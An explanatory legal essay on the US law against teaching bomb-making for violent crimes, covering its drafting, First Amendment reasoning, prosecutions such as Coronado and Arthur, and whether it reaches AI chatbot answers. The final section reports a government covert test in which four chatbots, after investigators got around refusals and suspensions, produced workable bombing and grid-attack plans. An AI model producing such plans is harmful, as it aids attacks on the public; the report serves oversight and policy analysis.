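# The US Ban on Teaching Bomb-Making for Violent Crime (18 U.S.C. § 842(p)) as a Model for Restricting AI Outputs

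## What does the law forbid, and why was it written so narrowly?

Congress added section 842(p) to Title 18 of the United States Code in August 1999, in the chapter that regulates explosives. The law makes it a federal crime to teach someone to make or use a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information on how to do so, if the speaker intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. Publishing the same instructions without that intent or knowledge is not an offence under this law. The law matters to AI policy because its drafters had to decide, under a constitution that strongly protects speech, when supplying dangerous know-how becomes a crime.

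### The elements of the offence

The law applies to "any person". *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), a legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, explains that this covers individuals, companies and other private organisations, but not the government itself. The forbidden acts are teaching, demonstrating, and distributing information "by any means". The Service thought this plainly included the Internet, because courts had already treated e-mail as distribution under other statutes and legislators had mostly talked about the Internet. The text does not mention advice on where to buy ingredients or how to get away afterwards. The Service thought a court might interpret the law to cover such advice, and that if not, prosecutors could probably charge it as conspiracy or as aiding the crime.

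The information must be about how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. Congress borrowed all three terms from older statutes, and they overlap considerably. "Explosive" is the widest term, covering gunpowder, detonators, firebombs and any mixture that may explode when ignited. Judge Gregory, dissenting in *United States v. Christopher Arthur* (2025), pointed out that courts have counted gasoline outside a pressurised container and methane released into the air as explosives. "Destructive device" covers bombs, grenades, mines and similar weapons, with an exception for things not designed as weapons. "Weapon of mass destruction" includes every destructive device and adds chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Teaching someone to make a pipe bomb therefore falls under the same subsection, and carries the same maximum penalty, as teaching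 someone to make a biological weapon.

Because the law covers such broad content, its mental-state requirements have to limit its scope. The intent limb, § 842(p)(2)(A), requires the speaker to intend that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. The recipient can be anyone, so a post addressed to strangers can qualify. The knowledge limb, § 842(p)(2)(B), requires the speaker to know that the recipient intends to use the information for such a crime, but the speaker need not want the crime to happen. The standard case is a bookseller who hands a manual to a customer who has just explained his plan to blow up a federal courthouse, even if the bookseller hopes the plan fails.

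Under either part of the law, a person commits the offence by teaching or distributing the information with the required intent or knowledge, even if nobody goes on to build a weapon or attack anyone. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $250,000, or a fine of $500,000 for an organisation.

The meaning of "federal crime of violence" has narrowed since 1999. Section 842(p) does not define the phrase, and the Congressional Research Service's 2003 analysis took its definition from 18 U.S.C. § 16. That section covered two kinds of offence: those with the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force against another's person or property as an element, and felonies that by their nature carry a substantial risk of such force. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), a deportation case, the Supreme Court struck down the "substantial risk" alternative as unconstitutionally vague.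 The Congressional Research Service's *High Court Strikes Down Provision of Crime of Violence Definition* noted that the ruling also narrows numerous other statutes that borrow the definition. Section 842(p) is one of them, so only the "element" half of the 2003 definition still applies. In *In re Amawi* (2019), Judge Nalbandian treated the "substantial risk" alternative as gone and the "element" alternative as intact, and left a § 842(p) conviction standing because the killings the defendant had in mind were murder.

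The surviving half of the definition covers less than it seems to, because courts look at the legal elements of the planned offence. An offence that a person could commit without force against others may not count, however violent the actual plan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Salas* (2018) petition describes a man who attacked a New Mexico tattoo parlour with two Molotov cocktails. An appeals court vacated his conviction for using a destructive device in a crime of violence. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Melaku* (2022) reports that another appeals court held that wilfully damaging government property did not qualify either. Both cases arose under § 924(c), which has a parallel definition, so they do not settle the meaning of § 842(p). But if courts apply the same reasoning there, a person who teaches firebomb-making for an arson attack on an empty shop may not have furthered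 a "crime of violence".

### From Oklahoma City to a private relief bill

The law began with the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in April 1995. Within hours, someone posted directions on the Internet for building the same type of bomb. That June, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed amending an antiterrorism bill to make it a crime to teach or distribute bomb-making information with guilty intent or knowledge. The Senate approved the amendment unanimously by voice vote. The conference committee, where negotiators from the two houses reconcile their versions of a bill, replaced it with an order for the Attorney General to study the question. Senator Joseph Biden tried to send the bill back to conference with instructions to restore the amendment, but the Senate set his motion aside by a vote of 51 to 48.

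Feinstein and Biden attached the proposal to the annual defence bill in 1996, but the conference committee removed it again. In the debate on the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Feinstein complained of the two removals and offered the amendment again, now supported by the Attorney General's study. The Senate accepted it, but the conference committee removed it a third time. In 1998 the proposal appeared in a private relief bill, which benefits one named party, in this case the Kerr-McGee Corporation. That bill stalled. Its successor, which included the bomb-making provision, passed both houses with little comment in the summer of 1999, and the President signed it.

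### What the Justice Department found in 1997

The wording that Congress eventually passed comes largely from a study by the U.S. Department of Justice (1997). For the study, the department set up a committee of its own lawyers together with officials from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), who searched libraries and the Internet, went through investigative files and reviewed the case law.

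Bomb-making instructions were easy to find. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely about making bombs and similar weapons. The FBI's explosives unit held some 48 underground titles, all easy to buy, and a single website listed over 110 texts. Much of the material was respectable. Manuals for mining, road-building and clearing farmland contained information just as useful to a bomber, and a suspect in a Kansas case admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about the murder of a federal judge.

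The evidence that criminals used the manuals was weaker. Investigators had found manuals in the possession of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and members of a Minnesota tax-protest group had learned to make the poison ricin from a mail-order pamphlet. ATF counted at least 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature the suspects had got from the Internet. The link was direct in a few cases, but in most the evidence was that the suspect owned a manual, which the Justice Department called strong circumstantial evidence of use. None of this shows what the bombers would have done without the manuals, or how many other readers never acted on them. FBI figures showed that bombing incidents rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department admitted that it had "no empirical data" on what share of the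 rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions. Its forecast that manuals would continue to help terrorists was based on what the FBI and ATF expected.

The Department made a stronger case that existing law had gaps. Suppose a seller supplies bomb instructions to a stranger who says he wants to blow something up, and the police arrest the stranger before he can. A conspiracy charge against the seller would probably fail, because conspiracy requires an agreement, and courts had held that a seller who knows about a buyer's plan but does not care has not joined it. A solicitation charge would fail because the seller has not persuaded anyone to do anything. Aiding and abetting makes a helper guilty of the crime he helps with, but only if he shares the criminal purpose and the crime actually happens. Neither condition is met here, and federal law had no general offence of attempting to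 aid and abet. It was also unsettled whether publishing instructions to the public, with no particular recipient in mind, could ever count as aiding.

Two other statutes came closer. The ban on material support for terrorism did not require a completed attack, but it covered only listed offences, and it was unclear whether a manual counted as "material support". An older law, § 231(a)(1), punished teaching the use of explosives, but only in connection with a "civil disorder", which requires violence by a group of at least three people. Prosecutors had rarely used it. The Department found only two reported decisions, plus a recent case in which six members of an Arizona militia pleaded guilty in December 1996.

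### Why a ban on the manuals was not an option

The Justice Department concluded that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, almost certainly ruled out the simplest remedy, outlawing bomb-making instructions themselves. It reached this conclusion by considering what exactly the government would be punishing.

The government can punish a manual for urging readers to commit crimes only if it meets the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), where the Supreme Court held that advocacy of lawbreaking is protected unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. The test is very hard to meet. In 1973 the Court protected a protester who had shouted about taking the street "later", because he had advocated illegal action at no definite time. A book that somebody may read next year is even further from imminence, and the Department doubted that written advocacy published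 to a general audience could ever be unprotected. However, a prosecutor may use what a manual advocates as evidence of why its author included the instructions.

The main worry about the manuals was their technical information, and a different line of cases governs that. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), which concerned a newspaper that had named a rape victim, the Supreme Court said that the state may punish the publication of true and lawfully obtained information, if at all, only by a measure narrowly tailored to "a state interest of the highest order". The Department was willing to assume that keeping instructions away from bombers is such an interest, but a ban would be hard to tailor to it. Congress was not going to ban the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or the government's own blasting handbook, and as long as those are available, suppressing another book with the same content protects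 nobody. The finding that instructions were widely available had made legislation look urgent, but it was also the best argument against a ban.

Foreseeable misuse was not enough to justify a broader law. Courts had consistently refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable when someone copied what they had shown, as when a viewer died imitating a hanging stunt on television. Anyone who publishes information about explosives, including the army and encyclopaedia publishers, can foresee that some unknown reader will misuse it, and could avoid that risk only by publishing nothing. A jury that disliked a book could also easily call its publisher reckless, even if the chance of misuse was slight.

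The First Amendment does not protect speech that is itself part of a crime. The Supreme Court held in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) that the state may outlaw a course of conduct even though people carry it out partly in words. Lawyers now call such words "speech integral to criminal conduct." A lookout who warns burglars that someone is coming only conveys a fact, but his warning is not protected. The same rule applies when the information is public. An architecture professor may show students the blueprint of a bank, but if he gives it to robbers to help them and they rob the bank, he is an accomplice, even if he copied the plan from a textbook. The crime does not have to be imminent either. A person who teaches someone in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April can be guilty of aiding the fraud.

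The drafters could therefore prohibit supplying instructions if the statute stayed close to accomplice liability. They kept it close by making guilt depend on what the supplier knew or intended.

### Purpose, knowledge and reasonable cause

The Justice Department insisted that intent mean an actual, conscious purpose of furthering crime. Civil courts sometimes treat people as intending the natural consequences of what they do, and under that standard a teacher could be convicted merely because misuse was foreseeable. The case is easy when a teacher wants a particular student to commit the crime. That is attempted aiding and abetting, which Congress had never made a general offence but which the Constitution allows it to punish.

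A publisher who wants unknown readers to commit crimes is a harder case. He works with no accomplice, and his book is not necessarily more dangerous than an identical one published for innocent reasons. The Department thought Congress could punish him too, but it had little legal support. It relied mainly on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), where the Supreme Court denied constitutional protection to a former CIA employee who exposed agents with the declared aim of obstructing intelligence work. The Department conceded that the Court had not said whether the bad aim alone was enough. A trial judge had recently reached the opposite conclusion in *Rice v. Paladin*, a civil suit over a manual for contract killers, though an appeals court rejected that view later in 1997. The publisher's intent would also be difficult to prove, since most publishers will claim to write for novelists and police officers.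 The Department suggested looking at a manual's stated aims, at marketing directed to criminals, and at whether the information had any lawful use.

The knowledge requirement was difficult to draft. Biden's example was a person who asks for bomb instructions and says outright that he wants them for a crime. The 1995 amendment was supposed to cover this case but might well have missed it, because it required the speaker to know that the information *would be used* criminally. When a statute requires knowledge of a future result, courts generally demand awareness that the result is "practically certain". The speaker could always argue that the person who asked might have lost his nerve, and this would be a good argument if no crime followed.

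The Department's solution was to ask what the seller knew about the customer's intention at the time of the sale. An intention is a present fact. In the Department's view, a person knows a present fact when he is aware of a high probability that it is true, and a customer who announces his plan will usually give the seller that awareness. A federal appeals court had held in 1996 that such awareness was enough only where the defendant had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the Department said the court was wrong.

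Another objection was that people with no criminal purpose would have to keep quiet. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt, whom the Justice Department quoted at length, considered this a more serious restraint than forbidding people to help with crimes they want committed. He also worried that speakers would not trust prosecutors and juries to judge what a speaker had known. The Department replied that the burden is small if the rule applies to one recipient at a time, because a bookseller who must turn away one customer may still sell to everyone else. However, it called the matter "far from certain."

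The Department also drafted a looser alternative, based on a 1996 law that punished anyone who transferred explosives with "reasonable cause to believe" that they would be used in a violent or drug-trafficking crime. If Congress applied the same words to information, a speaker would be guilty if there was good reason to believe that a particular recipient would use the information for a crime, even if the speaker didn't know it. The Department thought this standard would probably be constitutional in Biden's case, but vaguer suspicions posed a problem. Someone who posts technical material to an online newsgroup may know that one subscriber often rages against the government, and an instructor may notice a student whose questions seem a little off. If a jury could call that reasonable cause, the person posting might have to stop altogether, because they cannot exclude individual readers. The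 rule would then restrain general publication, and courts would be more likely to strike it down.

The drawback of the safer draft was that "fewer cases could be brought" under its tighter standard, according to *Report on Bombmaking Information on the Internet*, a summary in the Clinton White House files.

### The three texts compared

| | 1995 amendment | 1997 redraft | 1999 law |
|---|---|---|---|
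| Subject of the instruction | Making explosives | Making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction | As in the redraft |
| Guilty intention | That the information serve a crime, with room for a "natural consequence" reading | Purpose of furthering a crime, whoever the recipient | As in the redraft |
| Guilty knowledge | That the information will serve a crime | That a particular recipient intends to use it for a crime | That the recipient intends to use it for a crime |
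| Crime in view | Any federal offence, or a "criminal purpose" affecting interstate commerce | Any federal offence, or a state or local offence affecting interstate commerce | A federal crime of violence |

Sources differ slightly on the 1995 wording. In the Justice Department's version, the speaker had to intend or know that the information "will likely be used" for a crime. The Congressional Research Service printed the same clause without "likely". Including the word would have made the amendment even broader. The discrepancy does not affect the redraft, which dropped the prediction about how the information would be used.

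Congress kept the two mental states the Department had proposed almost unchanged but narrowed the range of crimes. The Congressional Research Service noted that the final version left out state offences but did not say why. The texts show that Congress also narrowed the federal offences covered, from any federal offence to federal crimes of violence. Ordinary murder is a state crime, so if a man asks for help with a pipe bomb and explains that he means to kill his neighbour, the person who teaches him violates § 842(p) only if the planned killing would also be a federal crime of violence.

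## How has the law been used, and have courts upheld it?

Prosecutors rarely charge anyone under § 842(p). Voice of San Diego (2007), reporting on a trial under the law, called it "seldom-used". In 2025, counsel in a federal appeal acknowledged that the case seemed to be one of the first prosecutions under the knowledge limb, then 26 years old. Totals for § 842 as a whole are a poor guide to how often prosecutors use subsection (p), because the section also covers offences such as dealing in explosives without a licence.

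Six documented cases give an idea of whom prosecutors charge. They are not a full list, since the Amawi conviction mentioned earlier is another.

| Defendant | Charged | Limb | Who received the instructions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Coronado | 2006 | Intent | A public audience that included two undercover officers | Hung jury, then a guilty plea in 2007 |
| Joshua Goldberg | 2015 | Not stated in the announcement | An informant | Arrested on a criminal complaint |
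| Marlonn Hicks | 2016 | Intent | An FBI source | 15 years |
| Beau Merryman | 2019 | Not stated in the announcement | Covert FBI employees | Guilty plea, 41 months |
| Christopher Arthur | 2022 | Knowledge | An FBI informant | Convicted by a jury, 20 years for this offence and 25 in total |
| Michail Chkhikvishvili | 2024 | Not stated in the announcement | An undercover FBI employee | Guilty plea, 15 years in May 2026, also for soliciting hate crimes |

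Five of the six dealt with an informant or an undercover FBI employee, and four of those five were urging an attack themselves. Goldberg told an informant to bomb a September 11 memorial event, according to the complaint summarised in the Department of Justice's *Florida Man Arrested for Illegal Distribution of Information Relating to Explosives*. Hicks wanted to carry out attacks in the name of the Islamic State and sent an FBI source two manuals on explosives and poisons, according to the Department of Justice's *Indiana Man Sentenced to 15 Years for Distributing Information on Explosives*. Merryman explained several kinds of bomb to covert FBI employees and told them to target federal law enforcement and electrical substations, according to the Department of Justice's *Marion County Man Sentenced for Distributing Bombmaking Instructions*. Chkhikvishvili, who led a white supremacist group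 called Maniac Murder Cult, directed an undercover FBI employee to poison Jewish children in Brooklyn and sent manuals on lethal poisons, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes*.

In these four cases, the person with the instructions was promoting the crime, and the recipient was only pretending to go along. The drafters had the most trouble with a different situation, in which a customer announces a criminal plan to an indifferent supplier.

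Arthur and Chkhikvishvili faced other serious charges, but Hicks received 15 years in prison for this offence alone. None of the six defendants was a company, or a publisher indifferent to what readers did. Arthur came closest, because he sold manuals through a business, but prosecutors charged him over a private lesson, not anything he had published. Prosecutors may have charged such a publisher in a case outside these six.

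### A murder manual and an arson lecture

Later courts rely most on *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), which predates the statute by two years. A contract killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and relatives of his victims sued the publisher, Paladin Enterprises. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the suit to go ahead. It held that Brandenburg's imminence requirement applies to advocacy but not to detailed help with a crime.

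Paladin made the court's decision easier by stipulating, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and commit murders. The ruling depends on that intent, but not entirely on Paladin's concession, since the court added that a jury could have inferred the intent without the stipulation. The court also said that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability for "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information, and declined to say when. *Rice* therefore supports the intent provision of § 842(p) much better than the knowledge provision.

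The case of Rodney Coronado tested the intent limb. Coronado was an environmental activist who had served a prison sentence for an arson attack on animal-research facilities in Michigan. In August 2003 he gave a public lecture in San Diego, shortly after an arson fire had destroyed an unfinished apartment complex in the city. During questions, he explained how he had made the device he used in Michigan. Coronado said the questioner had asked about that device, while the government said she had asked how to "make a bomb for an action".

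Coronado asked the trial court to dismiss the charge, arguing that the statute was overbroad and too vague for people to know what it prohibited. Judge Miller rejected both arguments in his 2006 *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. He reasoned that the statute punishes only teaching done with the specific intent that someone use the lesson for a federal crime of violence. Coronado had suggested that it might cover a novelist who describes a bomb while making a political point, or a speaker who tells a crowd that gasoline can be used in one. Miller replied that one can always imagine uncertain cases, and that this does not make a law vague. He also refused to apply the Brandenburg test to the statute on its face, because it does not target abstract advocacy. He left for trial the question of whether the First Amendment protected what Coronado had actually said.

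At trial, Miller brought back the Brandenburg test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors to decide if man called for arson*, he told the jurors that they could convict only if Coronado had meant to encourage "an imminent lawless action", a requirement that does not appear in the text of § 842(p). The evidence was also thin. The organiser's camera battery had failed before the questions began, and the two undercover officers disagreed about whether the questioner had said "bomb". The prosecutor accepted that Coronado had not specifically told anyone to use a firebomb and relied on the overall tone of the speech.

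The jury could not reach a verdict. That December Coronado pleaded guilty and, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California (2007), admitted that he had intended the device to be used for arson. FOX 6's *Activist Pleads Guilty After Arson Lecture* (2007) reported that he faced a year and a day in prison, out of a possible 20 years. Because the case ended in a plea, no appeals court reviewed Miller's ruling or decided whether the jury instruction was necessary. The same charge might fail today because the planned crime was arson and courts have since narrowed what counts as a "crime of violence".

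### *United States v. Arthur*

The law's knowledge provision did not reach an appeals court until 2025, in Arthur's case. His company, Tackleberry Solutions, sold manuals and videos on resisting "a tyrannical government". The FBI began investigating him after a fatal incident in 2020 involving one of his customers, Joshua Blessed. Agents found six of Arthur's manuals in Blessed's home, along with fourteen live pipe bombs identical to those described in the manuals.

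The FBI then had an informant, "Buckshot", contact Arthur and pay for a lesson. Buckshot said that ATF agents had been to his house and would probably come back, and that he wanted "to be ready". Arthur spent about three hours explaining how to defend the house against the agents, including with explosives, and offered to help build the most lethal of the arrangements he described. In July 2023 a jury convicted him after two hours of deliberation. The judge treated the lesson as promoting terrorism and gave him the maximum of 20 years for it, plus five for a weapons offence. Without the terrorism finding, the recommended range under the sentencing guidelines would have been 14 to 17½ years in total.

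On appeal, Arthur's lawyers, DuBois and DeSimone (2024), in *Opening Brief for Appellant*, challenged the whole knowledge limb as overbroad. They did not argue that the First Amendment protected this lesson. To win, they had to show that the limb's unconstitutional applications were realistic and far out of proportion to its lawful ones. They argued that it punishes speech without requiring any part of the Brandenburg test, which asks whether the speaker intends a crime and whether that crime is likely and imminent. A teacher could be guilty even if the student planned to wait ten years. DuBois and DeSimone accepted that the intent limb "may very well be constitutional", and pointed out that prosecutors could still use it if the court struck down the knowledge limb.

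The Fourth Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one on 3 December 2025. In *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, Judge Agee (2025) held that the knowledge limb mostly or entirely covers speech integral to criminal conduct. He reasoned that if Buckshot had announced his plan and Arthur had handed him finished explosives, Arthur would clearly have helped with the crime, and that teaching Buckshot to make them was no different. Aiding and abetting requires the helper to share the criminal's purpose, and the knowledge limb does not, but Agee considered this "a distinction without a difference" for the First Amendment. He reasoned that a person who knowingly gives a would-be bomber the means assists him whether or not they share a purpose. Agee conceded that most recognised examples of speech integral to crime involve a specific intent to commit one, but neither the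 Supreme Court nor his own court had ever required it.

Agee also limited what the knowledge limb covers. Arthur's lawyers had asked about a speaker who publishes instructions widely and later learns that one reader is planning an attack. Agee answered that the speaker must know of the plan at the time of teaching. If someone sends a book on bomb-making to ten people and one of them later reveals a violent plan, the sender has not committed the offence and does not have to recall the book. Agee added that the words "such person" suggest that the speaker must be addressing someone in particular. The government had argued that the intent limb fits general publication better. Agee called this "a good point" but did not rule on it.

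The comparison with aiding and abetting is less close than Agee suggested. He described shared intent as the only real difference, but aiding and abetting also requires that somebody commit the crime, as DuBois and DeSimone had pointed out. Agee also reasoned that Buckshot could not have carried out his plan "but for" the lesson. That reasoning is doubtful for bomb-making instructions in general, because the Justice Department found in 1997 that they were widely available. Agee did not really need this point, though, because sharing public information can still help someone commit a crime.

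### Judge Gregory's dissent

Judge Gregory accepted that Congress could punish what Arthur had done, but he objected to what else the statute might cover. It applies to information "pertaining to, in whole or in part" the making or use of an explosive, which in his view could include a physics lecture on combustion. Such a lecture is lawful only because the statute requires the speaker to know that a listener intends to use the information for a violent crime, and Gregory doubted that this requirement would protect it. Courts let juries infer knowledge when a defendant deliberately avoided learning the truth, as they have with a pharmacist who bought suspiciously cheap medicine. Gregory imagined a professor who receives a letter from a prospective listener describing violent plans, or who notices a listener's T-shirt suggesting a taste for violence. Even if no jury would convict, a cautious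 professor might cancel the lecture.

He also thought the knowledge limb was more likely than the intent limb to silence innocent speakers. Speakers know their own intentions, so an innocent speaker has little to fear from a law that punishes bad ones. But under the knowledge limb, guilt depends on what a listener intends, so a speaker who is unsure about the audience may say nothing. The government had assured the court that it meant to prosecute cases like Arthur's. Gregory replied that a court may not uphold an unconstitutional law just because officials promise to use it responsibly.

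Gregory warned against circular reasoning about speech integral to crime. If Congress could make speech a crime and then call the speech integral to that same crime, the First Amendment would protect nothing. The speech must be a means of committing some other offence. The only other offence here was the recipient's planned violence, and he thought that sharing facts without wanting the violence was too remote from it. Solicitation, conspiracy, extortion and perjury, by contrast, all require criminal intent. The facts are also usually public, so silencing one speaker does not stop the listener from looking them up.

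The T-shirt in Gregory's example gives a lecturer grounds to suspect what someone intends, but not knowledge of it. Congress did not adopt a proposed reasonable-cause standard, which was looser and might have covered this case. Gregory's example of the letter is a more serious problem. A lecturer who has read it may well know what one member of the audience intends, so Agee's requirement that the knowledge come first does not help. The lecturer could turn that person away, as the Justice Department expected a bookseller to do, but this is harder in a large hall or an open online class. Agee dismissed the physics-teacher examples in the defence brief as far-fetched and did not say how the law would treat an audience that includes one known attacker.

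Neither opinion resolves a problem that arises in every sting under the knowledge limb. The speaker must know that the recipient intends a violent crime, but an informant has no such intent, and in ordinary usage a person cannot know something that is false. Agee once referred to Buckshot's "purported intent" to murder federal officials, but otherwise reasoned as if the intent had been real. He did not have to address the problem because Arthur had not challenged the sufficiency of the evidence. Agee wrote that Buckshot told Arthur he wanted to kill ATF agents, but Arthur testified that Buckshot never said so, and DuBois and DeSimone noted that Arthur had repeatedly advised Buckshot to move house instead. A future defendant could still argue that the knowledge limb requires a recipient who actually intends the crime. The intent limb avoids the problem because a speaker can intend a crime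 that the listener would never commit.

There are no public reports of a petition for rehearing or for Supreme Court review. Law360's case page, *US v. Christopher Arthur* (2024), lists no coverage after the December ruling.

### Five weeks later, a different panel

On 9 January 2026, three other Fourth Circuit judges unanimously threw out the remaining convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic centre in Virginia. He had not been charged under § 842(p), but his case raised the question of when speech becomes assistance. Five days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, he told a group of young men to leave the United States, "join the mujahideen" and train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group in Pakistan. Several went to its camps, but none reached a battlefield. In 2005 a jury convicted him of soliciting and inducing crimes that included levying war on the United States, and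 he received a life sentence.

In *United States of America v. Ali Al-Timimi*, Judge Wynn (2026) found that Al-Timimi's speech was not incitement, because it specified no time or definite act, and that it was not aiding and abetting. Al-Timimi had told the men which group to join and which acquaintance could put them in touch with it. He had also told two of them to carry nothing suspicious and to ask for a lawyer if stopped at the airport. Wynn regarded this as encouragement with some general advice, not as participation in a particular crime. Arthur, by contrast, had given a man a plan for the man's own house, to use against the agents the man expected to visit.

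The two decisions are consistent on that point, but less so on intent. Wynn wrote that facilitation and solicitation both require an intent to bring about a particular unlawful act, and he described the unprotected category as speech that "intentionally solicits or facilitates a specific crime". Gregory had argued for much the same limit a month earlier. Wynn did not discuss *Arthur*. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Al-Timimi faced ordinary charges of aiding and soliciting, which have always required intent. He won mainly because he had provided so little concrete help. Wynn did not have to decide whether Congress may create a new offence based on knowledge. The *Arthur* panel did decide that question, and one panel of the Fourth Circuit cannot overrule another, so the knowledge limb remains valid in that circuit. A defendant in another circuit could still quote Wynn's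 opinion to challenge it.

### Why are there so few cases?

Agee thought prosecutions were rare because guilty knowledge is hard to prove. If it were easy, he reasoned, the constitutional question would have come up sooner. The inference is weak, since prosecutors might have had other reasons for not using the law, but the cases give it some support. The jury could not agree on a verdict for Coronado, who had described a past crime without telling anyone to repeat it. Proof is much easier when a defendant has spelled out the attack to an FBI employee, and Merryman and Chkhikvishvili both pleaded guilty. Difficulty of proof can therefore explain why prosecutors avoid ambiguous speakers, but not why they have brought so few cases against explicit ones.

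Overlap with other crimes explains more of the scarcity of § 842(p) cases. Prosecutors need the law only for conduct that the Justice Department found older offences didn't cover, and a teacher who urges an attack may already be committing one of those offences. Chkhikvishvili, for example, was also guilty of solicitation. Overlap within the statute may also explain why few cases rely on the teacher's knowledge of a recipient's plans. Most of the documented defendants wanted the violence they were giving instructions for, so prosecutors could use the intent limb, which is less vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

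Prosecutors also seem to have been cautious. When Coronado pleaded guilty, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of California said the case "was always about his felony criminal conduct, not his speech". In Arthur's case, the government had found pipe bombs matching his published manuals in the home of Blessed, a customer, but it based the charge on a lesson Arthur gave to an informant. Prosecutors may have been deferring to the First Amendment, or they may equally have lacked evidence that Arthur knew what Blessed was planning.

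It is also possible that few people commit the offence, but the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how many do. Five of the six documented cases depended on an informant or undercover employee who could report what the defendant had said. When someone privately teaches a real attacker, there is no such witness, and the teacher may be discovered only after an attack, when prosecutors can bring heavier charges.

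## Does the law already reach an AI system's answers?

In the § 842(p) cases described so far, a person supplied the instructions. A chatbot can supply the same instructions without anyone at the company that runs it knowing about the conversation. The acts that § 842(p) prohibits are broad enough to include some of these answers, but the offence also requires guilty intent or knowledge, which is hard to find when software writes the answer.

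### The GAO test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then the four most used generative AI platforms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators consulted experts to choose two scenarios, then randomly assigned each platform either a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

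Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that GAO judged workable. Two plans gave information on building and detonating a bomb, and named a specific building, date and time. The other two were for attacks on electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. In every test the investigators triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, and got around them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. GAO noted that the information was not new, but the platforms had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

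Investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The test shows that safeguards can fail, but not how often. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the companies behind the four platforms, told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of security, and had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

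Section 842(p) would not cover all four plans. The firearms plan probably falls outside it, because ordinary guns are neither explosives nor destructive devices. Whether it covers the drone plan would depend on whether the drone was meant to carry a type of weapon the statute lists. The two bomb plans clearly concern a subject the statute covers, but the investigators were not planning an attack, so no company could have known of one. If a real bomber had received the same answers, the company's guilt would depend on its own intent and knowledge.

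### Who distributes the information?

The software itself cannot commit the offence because it is not a "person" under the statute. It also has no intent or knowledge for a court to find. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a study of US liability law, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley called the search for an AI system's state of mind "largely fruitless".

A user who asks for instructions and keeps the answer to himself does not violate § 842(p), whatever he plans to do with it, because he has not taught or distributed anything. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions that the man behind the January 2025 explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to find guidance on explosives. Other laws apply to such users, including those against attempted murder and making unregistered bombs. A user violates § 842(p) only if he passes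 the instructions on with guilty intent or knowledge, whether they came from a chatbot or a library. The same is probably true if he has an AI agent send them to other people, because the law covers distribution "by any means".

It is less clear whether a company distributes information when its chatbot answers a question. In some copyright cases, courts have held that when software responds automatically to a request, the user, not the company, performs the act. Henderson and colleagues expected courts to treat chatbot companies less generously, because a company chooses to build and deploy a system that answers prompts, even if no employee decides how to answer a particular one. If they are right, the company has committed the act that § 842(p) prohibits, and the only remaining question is its mental state.

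A developer that releases a model for anyone to download is further removed from the answer, because it distributes a file of numbers that a user's computer later uses to generate text. A prosecutor could argue that the file is "information pertaining to, in whole or in part," the making of explosives, since the text the model learned from included such information. No court appears to have considered this argument, which would apply equally to models that nobody thinks of as weapons manuals.

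### Why the intent limb rarely fits

A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot rarely meets the intent prong, because it wants customers and gains nothing from a bombing. The companies in the GAO test had also built safeguards to prevent this kind of misuse. The failure of those safeguards might be evidence of carelessness, but even recklessness is not intent.

Henderson and colleagues described one way a company might become liable for helping criminals. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers. Suppose a company tells its raters to always reward helpful answers, and does not tell them to make an exception for requests for help with crimes. The raters would then knowingly make the model better at assisting criminals, on the company's instructions. Henderson and colleagues thought liability would probably require an egregious and provable lapse, and that such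 cases would be rare. Even this example does not fit the intent limb well, because raters who follow careless instructions do not intend the answers to be used in a bombing.

A more likely defendant is someone who deliberately adapts an existing model to help attackers. Henderson and colleagues mention a researcher who retrained a model on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for hate speech, and set it to post there automatically. If someone instead retrained a model on bomb manuals and released it publicly with a call to attack federal buildings, he would resemble the publisher of *Hit Man*, and the intent limb could apply despite the public release.

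### What does a company know?

The knowledge limb is harder to apply. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to blow up a courthouse full of people, and the chatbot explains how. A bookseller who heard the same words would know what the customer intended, but quite possibly nobody at the company running the chatbot has read the message.

A company can be guilty of a federal crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This has been settled since a 1909 Supreme Court decision about illegal railway rebates. At least in the Fourth Circuit, Judge Agee's opinion in *Arthur* requires the speaker to know of the recipient's plan when teaching.

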